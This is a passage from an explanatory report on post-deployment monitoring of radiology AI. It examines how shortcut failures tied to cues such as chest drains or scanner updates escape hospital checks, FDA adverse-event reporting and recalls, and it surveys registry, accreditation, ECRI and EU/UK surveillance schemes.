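| Scanner, software version, protocol and site of every image | Daily | Any value that was absent from the audit | Stop using the scores for those images until the model passes a test on a new set of them |
| Share of patients flagged, for each scanner and site | Weekly | A CUSUM limit that allows about one false alarm a year | Compare with the share that radiologists call positive |
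| Known cues, such as drains, in a sample of images | Monthly | A clear difference from the audit | Recalculate the expected sensitivity |
| Missed cases in each cue group | After each confirmed diagnosis | A CUSUM limit, such as 3 in the example above | Restrict the model to the other groups |
| Independent re-readings of 150 "normal" images | Monthly | Four or more misses | Suspend the model and re-read recent normal images |

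A hospital can estimate a drop in sensitivity by counting cues, without waiting for missed cases to accumulate. The invented model that finds 90% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 55% of those without has a sensitivity of 83% when 80% of cases have a drain. If that share falls to 50%, its expected sensitivity falls to 72.5%. The true figure may be lower, because the share is calculated from confirmed cases, which exclude untreated patients whose pneumothorax everybody missed.

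The reference period should be when the hospital audited the model. If the hospital compares each month's figures only with the previous month's, a slow change may never set off an alarm, and a sudden one will soon become part of the baseline. The hospital also needs to keep scores and image headers at least until the diagnoses arrive, which takes years in cancer screening.

When an alarm goes off, it helps to know whether other hospitals have the same problem. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects AI results, scan details and information from radiology reports. ACR says hospitals can use it to compare their figures with national ones for the same or similar products. A fall at only one hospital suggests a local cause, such as a scanner, while a fall everywhere suggests a problem with the product.

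Somebody also has to act on the alarm. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care that starts from the obligation to take specific actions when a system fails. Awais and Rehman recommend naming who is responsible for the model locally, who reviews its performance and who can pause it. They suggest starting with a team of a radiologist, an IT specialist, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead and a contact at the vendor. The physicist is likely to hear about a scanner update before it happens, which gives the hospital time to collect test images and arrange for radiologists to read without the model on the first day.

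## What regulators and reporting systems require, and what they catch

A cue failure that a hospital's own monitoring misses can still become known if somebody reports it. In the United States, reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most diagnostic imaging software as a medical device. The FDA publishes the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

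### One missed pneumothorax in the American system

Suppose the invented emergency department with 50 untreated pneumothoraces a year uses a model that misses 22 of them. Radiologists find 18 later the same day, when they reach those X-rays in the queue. The other four patients go home undiagnosed. Three get better on their own, and the fourth comes back the next day struggling to breathe and needs emergency treatment.

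The first 21 cases will probably leave no record outside the hospital. A radiologist who finds a pneumothorax near the back of the queue calls the treating doctor and has no particular reason to write to the manufacturer. The last case is different because American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, though they can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. But someone still has to look up the previous day's score and conclude that the software contributed, although a doctor also looked at the X-ray and sent the patient home.

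Manufacturers have a wider duty. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, as *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains. They have 30 days to report it, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. But the manufacturer can't report the 21 cases if the hospital never mentions them.

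If the hospital does file a report on the fourth patient, the report will contain little that points to a shortcut. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of 14 years of FDA data, lists the main contents of these reports as the device, its manufacturer, the type of event, the dates, a short description and the manufacturer's comments. The hospital might write that the software gave a low score to a patient with a collapsed lung. It would probably not mention that the patient had no chest drain, since nobody expects an undiagnosed patient to have one.

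### Why a missed diagnosis rarely counts as a malfunction

The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to perform as intended. A model with a documented sensitivity of 83% is performing as intended when it misses 17 of every 100 cases. The manufacturer could investigate the fourth patient's X-ray, find that the software ran normally, and close the file.

One miss is also weak evidence that anything is wrong. A model that misses 45% of cases is only 2.6 times as likely to miss a given case as one that misses 17%. If someone thought there was a 5% chance that the model was failing, one miss should raise that to about 12%, which is hardly enough to call it defective.

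Babic and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the device malfunctioned. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated. The reporting system collects single cases, so it can't record an error that is visible only across a group of patients.

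Collecting more single cases would not fix this, because the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Twenty-two reports of missed pneumothoraces would be alarming if the model had analyzed 50 cases, but consistent with the performance the manufacturer promised if it had analyzed 130.

### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Manufacturers and users had classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Two products, an instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports, so the higher percentage is weak evidence that AI errors reach the database as malfunctions. The study counted two reports on software that triages scans and none in the FDA's three categories of software for computer-aided detection and diagnosis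 in radiology.

Such low numbers could have an innocent explanation, since many of these products were new and some may have had few users. Babic and colleagues warn against judging a product's safety by its number of reports, because a manufacturer with many reports may simply be more diligent. Still, if radiology software has a false-negative rate of even a few percent, doctors must have encountered far more than two errors.

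The reports also lacked the details that an investigator of cue failures would need first. All 943 omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date. An analyst with only the FDA's reports could not have traced the jump in Mia's recall rate in Grampian to a software update. The researchers there could because they knew which machine had made each image and when.

A missed diagnosis sometimes reaches the database. In January 2019, a heart-scan analysis by the company HeartFlow came back negative for a patient who later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, a procedure that uses a thin tube to examine or treat the heart. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. The case came to light because the patient got worse and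 somebody checked the earlier result, which won't happen for most patients harmed by a shortcut.

The codes are another obstacle for researchers who sort the reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* grouped problems into 27 broad categories, one of which covers software, including AI systems. A code that broad can label a problem as software-related without specifying the scanner or the kind of patient.

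Recalls show a similar pattern. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 113 recalls, affecting 40 of 691 AI devices. Software caused 85 of the recalls, but the examples given are delays in starting the hardware, wrong medication doses, and scans that went missing or were assigned to several patients. Staff can notice all of these the day they happen. Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with a reported adverse event and 4% of the rest, so recalls may depend heavily on reports, although worse devices would also lead to more reports and more recalls.

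*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* includes a category for diagnostic or measurement errors, so a wrong output can lead to a recall. Its lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Most AI devices reach the American market without a clinical trial, though, which makes this less damning than it sounds. Publicly traded companies accounted for more than 90% of the recall events, possibly because their products have more users who could notice a fault.

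If reports and recalls miss cue failures, the manufacturer's surveillance matters more. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after installation. Hospitals can't rely on plans they haven't seen, though the true share may be higher because some manufacturers may have plans they don't publish.

### The check before sale, and a petition to skip it

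The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026) and over 1,600 by December (Yesil, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, 2026). Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This comparison can miss a shortcut that both devices share. If both rely on chest drains, for example, they may perform equally well on test images full of drains.

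The FDA requires test images for triage software to include enough cases from important groups, including groups defined by confounders and by how the images were made. A reviewer could therefore ask for separate results on images with and without drains, which could show whether the software relies on them. But no test before sale can cover a scanner update that a hospital installs two years later.

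Since 2022, American law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. The plans cover changes to the software, but a cue failure occurs when the images change and the software stays the same. A plan could still speed up the repair. Kheiron recalculated Mia's threshold after a scanner update, and a manufacturer whose plan already described that step could take it without waiting for a new review while the false alarms continued.

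In October 2025 the AI developer Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for some radiology software. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the exemption would cover software for triage, detection and diagnosis, but only from manufacturers that already had a clearance for a related product. They would also have to provide a "robust post-market plan", transparency and training for users. Harrison.ai argued that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only around 1% of its diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or Asia.

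One of the FDA's criteria for an exemption bears directly on cue failures. Users must be able to detect a change in the device's safety or effectiveness before it causes harm, unless the change would not materially increase the risk. According to the petition, radiologists could readily detect such changes by looking at the images, or routine testing would reveal them.

The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before it would have been granted automatically if the agency hadn't answered. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, a patient's true diagnosis may become known only after the software has contributed to a mistake. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The Michigan experiment supports the FDA here, because clinicians who saw the biased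 models' scores didn't discount them and became much less accurate.

The agency also doubted that one clearance proves a manufacturer can make the next product competently. It had reviewed several years of successful applications for one type of detection software and found that it had put every one on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the applications came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. This is good evidence that experienced manufacturers still submit inadequate tests. It doesn't show that the products were unsafe, because a hold can end with the manufacturer supplying better data.

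The FDA's third objection was that each manufacturer would judge the risk of its own device and decide what monitoring plan was proportionate, and the FDA would have no mechanism for evaluating the plans. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also lists the limitations of postmarket monitoring among the reasons for the refusal. Because cue failures so rarely reach the FDA's database, the agency was right not to accept monitoring as a substitute for testing. But the decision keeps the check before sale without adding the monitoring Harrison.ai had offered, so a hospital is no better protected against a later change in its images.

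### Who should do the monitoring

In nonbinding draft guidance from 2025, the FDA said that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as *From Bench to Bedside* notes. The FDA's reason is that a model's performance can be particularly sensitive to changes in its input data, which fits cue failures well.

In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that the agency was particularly interested in ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance over time. According to MedTech Dive, it received more than 100 comments, and the commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the work.

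AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality-system rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for validating designs and monitoring products after sale. It warned that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, and asked for rules that depend on each device's risk. The argument has some merit because manufacturers already have to handle complaints, and monitoring every product identically would direct effort to software that can do little harm. But a complaint system works only when a user notices a problem, and users do not notice these silent changes.

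The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further and suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and need no monitoring. The Grampian evaluation is a counterexample, because Mia's recall rate jumped although Mia had not changed. A risk-based rule should therefore consider how much the images a product receives can change, as well as whether its weights can.

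Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require monitoring that ranges from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk, and to add AI-specific problems to adverse-event reports. It pointed out that small rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

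Neither manufacturers nor hospitals can monitor cues alone. The manufacturer knows, or can find out, which cues were common in the training images, while the hospital knows when it has replaced a scanner or started to X-ray patients before treatment. A rule requiring manufacturers to monitor cues would therefore work only if hospitals had to tell them about such changes. If hospitals were responsible instead, manufacturers would have to disclose the training data.

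Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient-rights nonprofit, wrote in a comment that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. Most of the women Mia would have recalled unnecessarily would have been harmed in these ways, and adverse-event reports would not have recorded these harms.

Congress gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 funding, until February 2026, to assess its authority over AI devices after installation and report any changes needed in the law. The Congressional Research Service's June account describes the order but mentions no resulting report. It also describes a disagreement over whether the FDA needs new powers or its present ones are flexible enough. Guidance may come sooner than legislation, since the FDA has made AI guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance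 on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### ECRI's reporting network and its FDA contract

ECRI, the patient-safety nonprofit, has collected reports of device problems since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a way to report suspected AI errors. The service is free and confidential. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. Unlike the FDA's mandatory system, it invites reports of incorrect outputs that somebody caught before they reached a patient. In the invented emergency department, a radiologist could report the 18 delayed cases, and an investigator could ask whether those patients had anything in common.

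Somebody still has to suspect an error before it can be reported. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. About 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools that respondents encountered most often were programs that write up medical visits, so the survey provides little evidence about imaging. The number who were unsure is still worrying, because knowing about such errors is part of their job.

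On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system and says that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from a group of American hospitals. The results will go into independent reports and public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. In November, its chief executive had described a more modest project. Health Data Management reported that ECRI would help develop a way of evaluating devices, with no timetable or list of hospitals yet.

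This is the first of the FDA's efforts that could cover ordinary results as well as reported accidents. Whether it can detect cue failures will depend on what the hospitals record. A single accuracy figure per product could hide such a failure, but if the hospitals also recorded scanner software and treatments such as chest drains, ECRI could compare accuracy across those groups. The hospitals that volunteer probably already watch their software closely, so their results may look better than a typical hospital's.

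### A registry and an accreditation scheme for radiology

The American College of Radiology's registry already collects some of this information. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, member hospitals submit details of the equipment, protocol and software version, along with patient demographics, the AI's results and the text of the radiologists' reports.

A language model reads each radiologist's report and records whether the radiologist found the disease. The registry counts how often the AI's output matched that finding. The college calls the recorded finding a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. If the radiologist saw the AI's output first, the report may also repeat the AI's mistake.

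The registry would probably have revealed the Grampian update quickly, since a hospital could compare agreement before and after the new software version. It is less suited to chest drains, which don't appear in the equipment data. But radiologists usually mention drains in their reports, and the registry already covers AI products for pneumothorax and badly placed tubes. With little extra work, the college could use its language model to check whether each report mentions a drain, and publish the agreement rate for patients without one.

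This addition would also help with a limit of comparing hospitals with national figures. If a product misses untreated patients at every hospital, the national figure will be low too, so each hospital will look normal. Only a comparison between groups of patients would expose the shortcut.

Taking part costs between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus a $500 registration fee for newcomers. This is probably much less than a hospital would spend building its own system, but staff still have to investigate the disagreements.

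The college has also started to set standards for hospitals. In 2026 it approved a practice parameter, a set of professional recommendations, with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under it, a hospital should list its AI tools and their versions, test each one locally before use, monitor it for drift and define "stop rules" (American College of Radiology, 2026). An accreditation programme based on these recommendations followed on December 1, according to *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Ten pilot sites will begin in early 2027, and assessors will examine areas including local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring.

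Accreditation is likely to make more hospitals do these things, but a hospital could pass a local acceptance test with a good average result and never check the AI's results for untreated patients separately. The programme would be more useful against shortcuts if assessors asked to see results for each suspected cue.

### Duties in the European Union and the UK

European law puts a broader duty on manufacturers. Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to run a surveillance system for every device, actively and systematically gathering data on its quality, performance and safety throughout its life. They must also report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This trend rule comes closer than anything in the American system to covering an error that only appears in a group.

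In practice, a trend can be hard for the manufacturer to see. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size use the invented pneumothorax model, and a change at one of them raises its miss rate from 17% to 45%. The rate across all 100 rises only to 17.3%. To detect the change, the manufacturer would have to analyse each hospital separately, and somebody at the hospital would have to report the misses.

The regulation also requires clinical follow-up after sale, but lets the depth of that follow-up vary with the device's purpose and risk. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* concludes that radiology AI has mostly gone without systematic assessment after approval. It contrasts this with drugs, where continuing surveillance has revealed many safety problems and led to withdrawals.

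The EU's AI Act will add a second monitoring duty for most diagnostic imaging software. Manufacturers will have to analyse performance throughout a system's life, using data that may come from hospitals, and their instructions must give performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Hospitals could not yet rely on the new duty in December 2026 under either date.

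The UK strengthened its rules for Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers must now have a surveillance plan for each device, report serious incidents within 15 days, and report worrying trends. These duties resemble the EU's and also depend on somebody noticing an error.

The table compares the schemes by whether they collect the data that would expose a shortcut.

| Scheme | What creates a record | Data on cues | Data on subgroups |
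|---|---|---|---|
| FDA adverse-event reports | A suspected death, injury or malfunction | Only if the reporter mentions a cue | No error rates for any group |
| ECRI's reporting network | A suspected AI error, harmful or not | Possible, if an investigator asks | Single cases, with no totals |
| ECRI's FDA contract | Routine use at volunteer hospitals | Depends on what hospitals record | Depends on what hospitals record |
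| Radiology registry | Each AI result that a member submits | Scanner, protocol and software, but not treatments or ink | Demographics |
| Radiology accreditation | An assessor's review of a hospital | Only if local tests include them | Only if local tests include them |
| EU and UK surveillance | The manufacturer's plan, incidents and trends | Only if the plan includes them | Only if the plan includes them |

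Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also compare performance across groups and check whether similar patients get similar results. This check could expose a shortcut if the manufacturer compared two patients with the same disease, only one of whom had a drain. As Babic and colleagues acknowledge, conditions can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, so the proposal has the same gap as the existing duties.

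They also support a label, like the one on packaged food, describing the patients on whom a manufacturer trained and tested its product. The label could also list the scanners used in testing. With such a list, staff in Grampian would have known before the first mammogram that Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on the region's only type of machine. A hospital could not, however, learn from a label that its images had changed.
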